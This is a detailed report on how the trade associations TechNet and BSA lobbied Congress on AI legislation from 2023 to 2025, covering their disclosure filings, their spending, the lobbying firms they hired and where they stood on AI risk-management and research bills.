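# TechNet and BSA lobbying on federal AI legislation, 2023–2025

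## Who TechNet and BSA are, and what lobbying reports must disclose

TechNet and BSA are trade associations in Washington, D.C. Technology companies pay them dues for representation before government, and both have AI developers as members. Between 2023 and 2025, both lobbied Congress on artificial intelligence. They first lobbied on bills that would have required agencies or companies to assess the risks of AI systems, and then on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

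The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires those who lobby the federal government to register and file quarterly reports, which make TechNet's and BSA's federal lobbying spending public. Each report gives one total for all subjects, so when an association lobbies on AI, taxes and immigration in the same quarter, outsiders cannot tell from the report how much it spent on AI.

### TechNet

The venture capitalist John Doerr, Jim Barksdale of the browser company Netscape and John Chambers of the network-equipment maker Cisco founded TechNet in 1997. The names and date come from the IT History Society, whose entry partly confuses TechNet with an unrelated Microsoft service of the same name. Linda Moore, the president and chief executive, came from Democratic politics, where she was a long-time aide to Senator Evan Bayh. The Benton Institute's *Linda Moore to head TechNet* treated her appointment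 as a change of strategy, since her predecessor came more from business and technology.

TechNet is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. It took in $13.7 million in 2023, according to Intellispect's *Technology Network*, and $15.75 million in 2024, according to AssociationExecs' directory entry *TechNet*. Its expenses grew by about 27 percent, faster than its income, and almost exactly matched revenue in 2024. The directory lists membership dues and "supplemental dues" first among TechNet's sources of income.

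TechNet also lobbies state governments for its members through a 50-state programme, with regional directors in eight cities and contract lobbyists in its priority states. By its own count, it engaged on 808 state bills in 2025 and achieved the outcome it wanted 87 percent of the time. How much of this work its federal reports include depends on an accounting choice described later in this section.

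### BSA

BSA was founded in 1988 and is also a 501(c)(6). Its legal name is BSA Business Software Alliance, Inc., but for years it called itself "BSA | The Software Alliance", including in a July 2024 press release (BSA, 2024). By 20 November 2025, when it announced five new members (BSA, 2025), it was calling itself the Business Software Alliance again. Letters and filings under either name come from the same organization. Victoria Espinel is its chief executive, and Craig Albright runs its US government relations, so he is its main voice on bills in Congress.

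Policing software licences remains a large part of BSA's work. In its *Form 990*, the annual return that tax-exempt organisations file, BSA reported about 3,200 enforcement actions against companies using unlicensed software from October 2023 to September 2024. It also reported taking down about 137,000 web pages. AI comes first in the return's list of subjects on which BSA lobbied or "educated" policymakers.

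BSA's revenue that year was $29.3 million and its expenses were $30.3 million. Members' dues supplied $15.9 million, a little over half of revenue. The year before, according to ProPublica's *B S A Business Software Alliance*, revenue was $25.9 million and expenses were $28.6 million. BSA's income is nearly twice TechNet's, but the comparison overstates its weight in Washington because BSA also has to pay for enforcement work and operations in more than 30 countries.

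### Which AI companies belong to which association

OpenAI joined both associations, TechNet first. TechNet's notices welcoming OpenAI and Anthropic are undated, but its *Member Announcements* lists OpenAI, then Anthropic, then the Canadian model developer Cohere, apparently in the order they joined. Cohere joined on 1 October 2024. The dated releases in TechNet (2024) from 1 July to that day include no notice for OpenAI or Anthropic, so both had very probably joined by the end of June.

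It is harder to establish when the larger companies were members. CEO Update's *Moore tackles tough issues at TechNet as IT advances pose societal problems* names Apple, Meta, Google and Microsoft as TechNet members. The profile is undated but was written after Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. Google's Kent Walker and Amazon's David Zapolsky, the top legal and public-affairs executives at their companies, were on TechNet's Executive Council in both April 2025 and June 2026.

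Chon (2024), in *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member*, named Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, Zoom and Cohere as existing BSA members in July 2024. MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says* still listed OpenAI and Microsoft as members in 2026. Chon gave examples, not a full list, so a company missing from it may still have been a member.

| Company | TechNet | BSA |
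|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Joined before July 2024 | Joined July 2024; member in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Joined before July 2024, after OpenAI | Not among those named in 2024 |
| Cohere | Joined October 2024 | Member by July 2024 |
| Microsoft | Member; profile undated | Member in July 2024 and 2026 |
| Google | On the council in April 2025 and June 2026 | Not among those named in 2024 |
| Amazon | On the council in April 2025 and June 2026 | Not among those named in 2024 |
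| Meta | Member; profile undated | Not among those named in 2024 |

Zoom's chief operating officer, Aparna Bawa, chaired TechNet in April 2025, nine months after Chon placed the company on BSA's roster. At least four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and Zoom) have therefore had a place in both associations. Where the two associations took different positions on a bill, these companies' dues supported both positions.

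### Why the two might want different rules

TechNet's membership is very mixed. By its own account, it passed 100 companies some time after early 2025, and the recruits of the past few years include the chipmaker TSMC, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, the driverless-truck developer Stack AV, the College Board and Rover, a marketplace for dog walkers. A rule about synthetic voices matters a great deal to ElevenLabs but hardly at all to Rover, and a rule about the most capable models affects OpenAI and Anthropic but few other members. Moore told CEO Update that all members have "the same vote", whatever their size. Such a group will find it easier to agree on keeping regulatory burdens light than on the details of any particular regulation. Companies also join such groups partly to fight bills they dislike, as Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) noted when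 Cohere and TSMC joined.

BSA's members mostly sell software to other organisations. When a bank buys an AI tool to screen loan applications, AI bills usually call the seller the developer and the bank, which uses the tool, the deployer. If a bill makes the developer answer for everything a customer does with the product, the seller carries a risk it cannot see or control. If each side answers for its own part, the law may even help sales, because it gives cautious corporate buyers a standard to cite. When OpenAI joined BSA, Espinel described the group's purpose as policies that "build trust in AI and promote its adoption", which fits that commercial interest. Business-software sellers thus have a reason, which a dating app or a small start-up does not share, to accept moderate risk-management duties.

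This is an inference from what the members sell, and the overlap in membership weakens it. Microsoft and OpenAI sell to both businesses and the general public. The two groups' interests also align on one subject, because a company with customers in all fifty states would rather follow one set of AI rules than fifty, whether it sells payroll software or rides.

### Who must register, and what counts as lobbying

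Filers follow the rules in the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Clerk of the U.S. House and the Secretary of the Senate issued jointly. The guidance does not have the force of law, and the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement.

Registration begins with a person. An individual is a lobbyist for a given client if someone pays them for the work, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time they spend on that client over any three-month period. An organisation that employs such a person must register once its lobbying expenses go above a quarterly threshold. A lobbying firm has a lower threshold, which it applies to its income from each client separately. Both rose partway through the period, as Inside Political Law's *LDA Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying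 Firms* (2025) recorded:

| Quarterly threshold | 2023–2024 | From 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation with its own lobbyists | $14,000 | $16,000 |
| Lobbying firm, per client | $3,000 | $3,500 |

The registrant then has 45 days to register, and after that it must file a report for every quarter on a form called the LD-2. An in-house report is the association's own LD-2, which gives its total lobbying expenses. An outside-firm report is the LD-2 of a lobbying firm the association hired, which gives the fees the firm earned from the association.

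A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official on a client's behalf about matters such as legislation. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and senior political appointees in the agencies. Lobbying activity includes these contacts, the planning, research and background work done with a contact in mind, and coordination with other groups' lobbying. An analyst who writes the briefing for a meeting with a senator's staff is doing lobbying activity even without attending, and the cost belongs in the association's total. A routine request for a meeting or for the status of a bill is not a contact, but it counts as lobbying activity if it supports one. The LDA's definition excludes lobbying of state governments and grassroots lobbying, which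 is appealing to the public to press their representatives.

Filers round their figures to the nearest $10,000, or report "less than $5,000". Each quarterly amount can be off by up to $5,000 and a year's total by up to $20,000, so small changes between quarters may only reflect rounding.

The reports also reveal little about who paid for the lobbying, and readers can't work out from an LD-2 what OpenAI or Microsoft contributed. An association has to name a member company only if that company contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and actively helps plan or supervise it. Paying dues, attending general meetings and answering questionnaires all count as passive. An association that lists its members on a public website can leave out even an active member, unless that member plans or controls a substantial part of the lobbying, which the guidance puts at roughly 20 percent.

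### Three ways of counting, and one way of counting twice

An organisation reporting its own lobbying expenses may choose among three accounting methods, labelled A, B and C on the LD-2 form. Method A uses the LDA's own definitions. Method B uses the definition in section 6033(b)(8) of the tax code, which concerns certain charities. Method C uses the definition in section 162(e), which applies to businesses and trade associations. For TechNet and BSA, the practical choice is between A and C. Companies cannot deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying, so an association already has to calculate that share for tax purposes, and Method C lets it use the same result in its LDA report.

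The choice of method changes what the reported total includes. The tax-code definition includes state and grassroots lobbying, and the Clerk's guidance explicitly prohibits filers who use it from subtracting either, but it covers fewer executive-branch officials. For an association with a 50-state programme, Method C could produce a much larger "federal" lobbying total than Method A from the same work. Comparing two associations, or one association across several years, is only safe if the method is the same throughout.

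On its tax return for the year to September 2024, BSA reported $2,544,374 in lobbying and political spending that was non-deductible under section 162(e), equal to about 16 percent of members' dues. This figure is not directly comparable with BSA's LD-2 reports, which follow calendar quarters. BSA also reported exactly the same amount on another line of the return as lobbying fees to people outside its staff, so it is unclear how it treated its own employees' time.

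The most common mistake in adding up lobbying money is counting outside firms' fees twice. An organisation with its own lobbyists must include in its total whatever it pays to outside firms, even though those firms file their own reports. In the guidance's example, a trade association spends $10,000 on its own staff's lobbying and pays a firm $7,000. Its expenses are $17,000, which it rounds to $20,000 in its report. The firm separately reports its $7,000, rounded to $10,000. Someone who adds the two reports gets $30,000 for lobbying that cost $17,000. The outside firms' reports are still worth reading because the hired lobbyists' names appear only there.

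OpenSecrets, the non-profit whose lobbying database journalists quote most often, avoids double-counting in the same way. For an organisation that files in-house reports, it adds up the quarterly totals and treats outside firms' fees as already included. It uses the outside firms' reports to calculate the total only when an organisation relies entirely on hired firms. Its annual figure for TechNet or BSA is therefore the sum of four rounded numbers, based on whichever definition of lobbying the association chose.

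## What the two associations reported spending, 2023–2025

TechNet spent $570,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules for technology companies, compiles its totals from federal lobbying filings. The table has no other quarterly total for either association.

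| Year | Association | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | TechNet | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2023 | BSA | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2024 | TechNet | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2024 | BSA | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2025 | TechNet | $570,000 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
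| 2025 | BSA | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

"Missing" means that the table lacks the amount for that quarter, not that the association spent nothing. The associations' reports are in the federal lobbying database under registrant numbers 69116 (TechNet) and 7554 (BSA).

TechNet's spending varies too much to estimate its 2025 total reliably by multiplying the first quarter's $570,000 by four. It spent $370,000 in the first quarter of 2026, 35 percent less than a year before, and $440,000 in the second, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). These differences are too large to be explained by rounding. It is unclear whether spending was unusually high in early 2025 or unusually low in early 2026.

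TechNet spends a modest share of its money on federal lobbying. Its 2024 revenue was $15.75 million, or about $3.9 million a quarter, and its quarterly lobbying spending of $570,000 is roughly a seventh of that.

The closest figure to a total for BSA is the $2.54 million on its tax return for the year to September 2024. BSA also entered $769,955 on that return as a "reasonable estimate of next year nondeductible lobbying". This is probably excess lobbying expenses carried over from that year, not a forecast that its lobbying would fall by 70 percent. The entry appears in a list of carryovers, and the tax form lets an association that lobbies more than it told its members to expect carry the excess into the next year's estimate.

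### Outside firms

Both associations also hired lobbying firms, whose fees should already be inside the associations' own totals.

| Client | Firm | Period | Fee | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Avoq | Four quarterly reports, year unclear | $240,000 in all | Technology, trade, consumer safety, privacy, AI, outbound investment |
| TechNet | Smith-Free Group | Q1 2025 | $30,000 | Privacy legislation |
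| BSA | Ridge Path Strategies | Q2 2025 | $15,000 | Digital trade, cybersecurity, procurement |
| BSA | Ridge Path Strategies | Q3 2025 | Missing | Missing |
| BSA | Ridge Path Strategies | Q4 2025 | $30,000 | Digital trade, AI, cybersecurity, procurement |
| BSA | CGCN Group | Q2 2025 | Missing | Seven issue areas, AI among them |

The Avoq total comes from Congress.wiki, a site that repackages lobbying filings. It averages $60,000 a report, twice the $30,000 Smith-Free earned in the first quarter of 2025. Smith-Free's fee equals about 5 percent of what TechNet reported for that quarter. The firm put one lobbyist on the account and listed only "discussions relating to privacy legislation", so it disclosed no work on AI.

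A rise in a lobbying firm's fee is weak evidence of what a client spent on AI lobbying, as Ridge Path's work for BSA shows. The firm earned $15,000 from BSA in the second quarter of 2025 and did not mention AI in its report (U.S. Senate, 2025). By the fourth quarter, the fee had doubled and Ridge Path had added "artificial intelligence" to its description of its trade work (U.S. Senate, 2026). But Ridge Path's record for BSA took effect on 18 April 2025, so its first fee may cover a shortened quarter, and by the fourth quarter it had assigned a second lobbyist to the account. Its fourth-quarter report also listed S. 1071, the bill that became the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, a yearly defence bill to which Congress often attaches unrelated measures.

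CGCN's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second quarter shows a client number but no readable name or fee, though it is safe to infer that the client was BSA. CGCN described its work in almost exactly the words BSA used in its own report for that quarter, including the same bill numbers. ProPublica's *Lobbying by BSA, The Software Alliance* also lists all five lobbyists named in the CGCN report, as well as Mike Nielsen, who signed it.

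BSA was buying Republican connections from both firms. CGCN's John Stipicevic had been deputy chief of staff to House Majority Leader Kevin McCarthy, and Jay Cranford had advised John Boehner on policy. Ridge Path's Brian Diffell had worked for Roy Blunt in both the House and the Senate. Such connections are useful in a Congress with Republican majorities, though the three men's biographies do not show whom they met for BSA.

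The table probably doesn't list all of BSA's firms. FifeStrategies, a government-relations firm in Iowa, has had a client record for BSA since February 2022. Searching by client name can also miss firms, because the databases list CGCN's client under a form of "BSA", while Ridge Path registered its client as "Business Software Alliance, Inc." For example, Congress.wiki's page *Business Software Alliance, Inc* lists Ridge Path's work but none of CGCN's.

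### Why the reports give no AI share

TechNet's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025 illustrates the format. It gives a single spending total, then a page for each general issue area with a description of the subjects, the government bodies contacted and the lobbyists involved. The form has no issue code for AI, so filers list AI lobbying under other codes.

TechNet filled in seven issue areas:

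| Issue area | What TechNet listed | AI named? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer industry | Twelve subjects, including artificial intelligence and the National AI Research Resource | Yes |
| Copyright | Copyright issues related to AI | Yes |
| Trade | Seven subjects, including digital trade, tariffs and export controls | No |
| Transportation | Autonomous vehicles and drones | No |
| Energy | Permitting reform and renewable energy | No |
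| Labor | The gig economy and workforce | No |
| Defense | The NDAA | No |

TechNet lobbied the House, the Senate and the White House Office on both subjects that name AI. The only bill it identified anywhere was the NDAA. It listed no bill on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, but it may still have lobbied on it. The words "Artificial Intelligence" would cover preemption, and the defence entry could too if TechNet sought an AI provision in the NDAA.

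The staff list does not show how the money was divided among the areas either. The same four people (Drew Hudson, Elizabeth O'Bagy, Bryn McDonough and Michael Ward) worked on the computer-industry subjects and on trade, and Ward is listed under all seven areas. TechNet did not have to report how many hours Ward spent on each.

Some websites, such as Congress.wiki, estimate spending on each issue by dividing a filing's total equally among the issue areas it lists. This method assigns AI two-sevenths of the total in TechNet's report, or 29 percent. But only two of the twelve computer-industry subjects name AI, and dividing that area's share equally among its subjects lowers the figure to 17 percent. Dividing the total equally among all 27 subjects in the report lowers it to 11 percent. Dividing by whole issue areas and counting self-driving cars as AI gives 43 percent. All four figures come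 from the same report, and none is based on information about how the money was actually spent.

Splitting spending equally among issue areas can also create apparent trends. In the same report, TechNet removed seven issue areas that no longer applied, including immigration, taxes, banking and telecommunications. If all fourteen areas had been on its previous report, AI's calculated share would have doubled from 14 to 29 percent even if TechNet had done no additional work on AI.

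Estimates of TechNet's spending on AI lobbying depend on which issue areas are counted as AI. For example, TechNet's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 lists eight issue areas, and Issue One gives the total as $440,000. If that total is split evenly, the two areas that name AI outright would get $110,000. Adding consumer issues, where TechNet had begun to list the CHATBOT Act, raises the estimate to $165,000, and adding self-driving cars raises it to $220,000, twice the first figure.

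### What BSA named, and what it left out

BSA gives more detail. In its own filing for the second quarter of 2025, *Lobbying Report* (2025) in the U.S. Senate's database, it listed "the development of Artificial Intelligence generally" and then five measures by name:

- the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images posted without consent
- the CREATE AI Act, on a national research resource
- the AI Whistleblower Protection Act
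- the RISE Act, on developers' liability
- the Adversarial AI Act, on agencies' use of foreign AI

CGCN listed the same five but reported contacts only with the House and Senate. BSA's own staff also contacted the White House, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the U.S. Trade Representative.

Neither BSA nor CGCN named the moratorium in their filings, even though the House passed it that quarter as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for a period of years. Its omission is weak evidence about whether BSA lobbied on it, because the word "generally" is broad enough to cover a provision of a budget bill.

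The two associations are also hard to compare because they fill in their lobbying forms differently. TechNet listed the National AI Research Resource as a subject, while BSA listed the CREATE AI Act, the bill to establish it. Counting named bills would make BSA look far more active on AI, partly because of this difference in reporting.

Named bills are more useful for following one filer over time. ProPublica's list of bills in the outside firm's work for BSA goes up to early 2024. It includes the National AI Commission Act, the House and Senate versions of the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. None of these bills is in the reports from mid-2025. Their absence is consistent with a change of agenda, but it could also be solely because bills lapse when a Congress ends, as one did in January 2025.

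### The members' own lobbying

Both associations spent far less than their largest members. Meta spent a record $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. That is about 46 times TechNet's $570,000.

Company totals vary by source. Legis1's *Lobbying Organizations*, a ranking of the 50 biggest spenders, puts Meta at $30.0 million for the same year. Legis1 warns that published totals differ because filers amend their reports, because publishers treat subsidiaries differently, and because an organisation with both its own lobbyists and outside firms "can be counted more than one way". Meta used 22 outside firms. The gap of nearly $4 million is about what one might expect if Legis1 had added their fees to a total that already included them, but its explanation does not make clear whether it did. The table's figure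 for Anthropic comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

| Company | 2025 spending | Change from 2024 | Legis1's figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Up about 8% | $30.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | Up nearly 12% | $17.0 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Down 2% | $12.9 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | Up more than 330% | Not in the top 50 |
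| OpenAI | $2.99 million | Up about 70% | Not in the top 50 |
| Amazon | Missing | Missing | $18.8 million |
| Apple | Missing | Missing | $14.0 million |
| Oracle | Missing | Missing | $11.9 million |

These totals also cover lobbying on every subject, and for Meta or Apple that includes much besides AI. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic probably reflect AI lobbying more closely, since AI is their whole business, but even they lobby on subjects such as energy and tax.

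OpenAI and Anthropic overtook TechNet in federal lobbying spending within a year. In the first quarter of 2025, TechNet spent $570,000, compared with $360,000 for Anthropic and about $550,000 for OpenAI, an estimate based on Issue One's growth figure. A year later, OpenAI spent $1 million and Anthropic nearly $1.6 million, while TechNet spent $370,000. In early 2025, an AI developer could still join TechNet and gain a larger federal lobbying operation than its own. By 2026 that was no longer true of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the remaining benefit of membership for them was mostly association with other members.

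Lobbyist counts show a similar pattern. In *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. They found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. About 90 percent of the 2025 group had lobbied on AI itself.

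This total counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year the same as one who worked on nothing else, so it measures how widely lobbyists took up the subject rather than how much effort they put into it. It also misses lobbyists who used vaguer words. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of an entry for "energy infrastructure" that was about data centers.

The number of lobbyist-client pairs, in which a person with five AI clients counts five times, rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. The Information Technology Industry Council, another technology trade association, had 45.

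Neither TechNet nor BSA appears in the published ranking, which stops at clients with 28 AI lobbyists. Their filings suggest that both had fewer. TechNet listed four in-house lobbyists on AI in the third quarter of 2025. BSA had at least eleven over the year: four on its staff, five at CGCN and two at Ridge Path.

### Advertising and political committees

Lobbying reports do not itemize some of the associations' political spending. An LD-2 report has no line for advertising, for example, so it would not show what TechNet's "AI for America" advertising campaign cost. Advertisements that press for or against legislation belong in TechNet's total only if it uses the tax-code definition of lobbying, and those that simply praise AI may not belong there at all.

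Donations to candidates go through political action committees (PACs), which report to the Federal Election Commission. BSA's PAC raised $32,346 and spent $38,131 in the two years to the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Bsa, The Software Alliance Pac*, which lists Craig Albright as treasurer. BSA paid Ridge Path more for two quarters' work than its PAC spent in those two years. The PAC spent nothing on independent campaigning for or against candidates. TechNet also has a PAC, but this report does not include its totals.

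The large election contributions came from technology companies and executives rather than the two associations. Issue One put their contributions to their super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts, at more than $190 million for the 2026 midterm elections.

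## 2023–2024: AI frameworks and risk-management bills

The 118th Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025. By October 2024, TechNet (2024) had counted more than 150 bills and 45 hearings on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted a comprehensive AI law. His SAFE Innovation Framework set out five principles for the law and a plan to work outside the usual committees, according to Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023).

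BSA asked this Congress to place new legal duties on companies that build or use high-risk AI, meaning AI used in decisions with serious effects on people. TechNet wanted Congress to rely mostly on existing law. The two associations agreed that the government should pay for AI research and testing.

Both also built their proposals around the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST is the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. An organisation that follows the guide assigns responsibility for AI risks, identifies where they could arise, measures them and acts to reduce them. Before NIST wrote the guide, BSA and other technology groups had asked House appropriators to support such a framework.

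### BSA's model for high-risk AI

BSA made its main case in September 2023, when its chief executive appeared before a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Espinel (2023), in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, told senators that voluntary best practices were "not enough" and urged them not to wait. Espinel asked Congress to require companies to:

- set up risk-management programmes for their AI systems
- carry out yearly impact assessments for high-risk uses
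- certify publicly that they had met these requirements

In an impact assessment, a company identifies what could go wrong with a system, estimates how serious the harm could be and records what it did in response. Espinel gave the example of an algorithm that hospitals used to find patients in need of urgent care. Its designers used past healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so less had been spent on treating them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The designers could have caught this in an assessment at the design stage by asking whether spending was a fair measure of need.

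BSA wanted separate duties for developers and deployers. The developer of a loan-screening tool can describe the training data, but the bank using it is better placed to know whether an employee reviews the tool's decisions and whether applicants complain. Espinel argued that each company should assess the risks it can see.

Espinel defined high-risk uses as those that determine whether someone can get housing, a job, credit, education, healthcare or insurance, or can enter a place open to the public. A powerful general-purpose model would therefore count as high-risk only when put to such a use, for example when an employer screens applicants with it. The proposed duties did not cover dangers that come from a model's capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Espinel also did not propose licences, outside audits or penalties, so her proposal depended heavily on companies assessing themselves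 honestly.

BSA was more guarded about rules for the most capable systems. In September 2024, senators were considering annual defence bill amendments on the physical security and cybersecurity of "highly capable" AI, and BSA asked them to narrow the powers involved (Weber, 2024, *BSA Urges Congress to Revisit NDAA Amendments*). BSA's own requests for the bill, sent in March, were for more spending on AI research and consistent rules across the government.

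BSA also wanted federal agencies to follow the NIST framework when they bought AI for high-risk uses. Kate Goodloe, a managing director at BSA, told a House subcommittee in December 2023 that this would make the government a "market leader on responsible AI" (Goodloe, 2023, *Testimony of Kate Goodloe*). As a precedent, Goodloe cited the requirement that agencies use NIST's cybersecurity framework, in place since 2017. Goodloe also asked the White House budget office to give agencies more time than its draft AI guidance allowed, and to protect trade secrets in the paperwork the guidance required.

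### TechNet's principles

TechNet was much warier of new duties. In May 2023, TechNet (2023) wrote to Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, who had asked how its members used the NIST framework. TechNet praised the framework as a model for any future regulation and said Congress should pass a federal privacy law before legislating on AI. It opposed "blanket prohibitions and overly prescriptive requirements", including the six-month pause in AI development that an open letter had proposed in March. It argued that a pause would only give foreign competitors time to catch up.

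That October, days before President Biden's executive order on AI, TechNet (2023) released a fuller set of principles, its Federal AI Policy Framework. New rules should fill gaps in existing law, it argued, and address harms that are known or that regulators can reasonably anticipate. Its positions on the main regulatory tools were:

| Tool | TechNet's position in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Government approval of AI systems | Match it to the risk of the use; broad requirements would entrench the leading companies |
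| NIST framework | Promote it, but keep it voluntary |
| Transparency and audit reports | Require them only for high-risk uses |
| Independent audits | Too early to make them compulsory |
| Lawsuits by private individuals | Avoid them |
| State AI laws | Prevent a "patchwork" through a consistent federal framework |

TechNet opposed compulsory audits for practical reasons. It said that AI auditing had no established credentials like those in financial services, that some developers' internal checks were far better than anything outsiders offered, and that an auditor with access to a company's systems could leak trade secrets or create a security risk. The lack of credentials was a real problem in 2023, but it justifies delaying compulsory audits and building an auditing profession, not relying on internal checks permanently.

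The two associations disagreed most clearly over AI in hiring, housing and credit. BSA listed these among the high-risk decisions that needed new safeguards, while TechNet argued that civil-rights laws already covered them and that further obligations would be "unnecessarily duplicative". Those laws forbid landlords and employers to discriminate, with or without software, but they mostly work after the harm is done, when someone suspects discrimination and can prove it. An impact assessment is supposed to find the problem before anyone loses a job or a loan.

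TechNet disagreed with Microsoft, one of its largest members, on licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed that an independent body license certain AI models and uses. Microsoft's president told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company supported this approach, on the same day as Espinel's Senate appearance (Smith, 2023). TechNet did not reject government approval altogether, but it warned about entrenching "leading existing players", a concern that applies to companies like Microsoft, which can afford a licensing process that a start-up might not survive.

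### What the main bills would have required

BSA's hired lobbyists worked on all three main bills on AI risk and regulation, but ProPublica's record of that work does not show whether they supported or opposed them. ProPublica's *Lobbying by TechNet*, the equivalent record for an outside firm working for TechNet, lists none of the three bills.

The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act (S.3205 and H.R.6936) would have directed the White House budget office to issue guidance requiring agencies to build the NIST framework into how they manage their own use of AI, according to Akin's *Sens. Jerry Moran (R-KS) and Mark Warner (D-VA) Introduce the Federal Artificial* (2023). Companies selling AI to the government would also have had to follow the framework, as the House sponsors explained in Falls Church News-Press' *Reps. Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinary Introduce Bipartisan Bill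 to Establish A.I* (2024). Companies with no government customers would have had no new duties.

*Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (Office of Senator Jerry Moran, 2023) lists Workday, Microsoft and Okta, all BSA members, as endorsers of the bill. BSA was not among the endorsers, but Goodloe's testimony a month later backed the same approach. TechNet's preference for a voluntary framework is hard to reconcile with binding vendors to it, though TechNet did not publicly oppose the bill.

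**The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act** (S.3312) went much further because it would have regulated private companies directly. As introduced in November 2023, it would have required organisations using "high-impact" AI, for decisions such as those on housing, jobs and credit, to send transparency reports to the Commerce Department. Organisations with "critical-impact" AI, such as systems that run critical infrastructure, would have had to assess the risks and certify that they met the department's standards. The department could have fined companies that broke the rules.

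This was close to BSA's model, including the use of self-certification. In *Bipartisan AI Bill Shows Growing Consensus on Countering Bias* (2023), BSA called the bill's approach "a critical step" and said it matched the industry's "consistent advocacy". It promised to help pass "meaningful legislation" but did not explicitly endorse this bill. IBM, a BSA member, endorsed it in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, published by the Office of Senator John Thune. In the same document, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) welcomed the bill but asked for risk categories based on how companies use AI, not on their industry.

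The National AI Commission Act (H.R.4223) would have created a 20-member commission drawn from computer science, civil society, industry, labour and government (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations*, 2023). The commission would have reviewed existing regulation, recommended any new government bodies and written three reports. The bill would have imposed no duties on companies. Neither TechNet nor BSA appears to have taken a public position on it.

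### Research, testing and the joint letters

TechNet mostly endorsed bills that gave the government work or money. In 2024, it backed seven AI bills, none of them among the three above. Six concerned research, education, workforce skills or support for NIST. The seventh, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, requires online platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images.

One of the seven, the CREATE AI Act (S.2714 and H.R.5077), would have made the National AI Research Resource permanent. The programme gives researchers and students access to computing power and data that few universities can afford. TechNet led a coalition letter to House leaders in September 2024 and announced it in *The Legislation Codifies the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The 13 other signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, the Computing Research Association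 and several rival trade groups. BSA did not sign, although Goodloe had listed the resource's pilot programme among the executive order's "positive steps".

Both associations supported giving a permanent legal basis to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that developed ways to test advanced AI models. The Future of AI Innovation Act (S.4178) in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R.9497) in the House would each have done this. NIST cannot regulate companies, so neither bill would have given the government power to block an unsafe model. TechNet endorsed both bills and later said that the institute should concentrate on "measurement science".

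BSA signed a joint letter supporting the institute in July 2024. TechNet joined it on a second letter in October, which ITI and ARI (2024) organised (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation). The 66 signatories also included:

- the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere
- groups worried about severe AI risks, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice
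- the consumer group Public Knowledge
- Carnegie Mellon University, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and the National Retail Federation

The letter asked for an institute that would test systems before release. Such a broad coalition was possible because the bills left open what should happen when a model fails a test, the question on which the members disagreed.

Ten days later, TechNet sent congressional leaders its own priorities for the end of the session. Its first request was "full federal preemption" of state AI laws. TechNet had tracked 69 state AI bills in 2023 and was already tracking 473 in 2024. It also repeated its support for the institute and the CREATE AI Act, and asked for consistent definitions of AI across bills.

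### What became of the bills

None of these risk-management, research-resource or safety-institute bills became law before the Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

| Bill | BSA | TechNet | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
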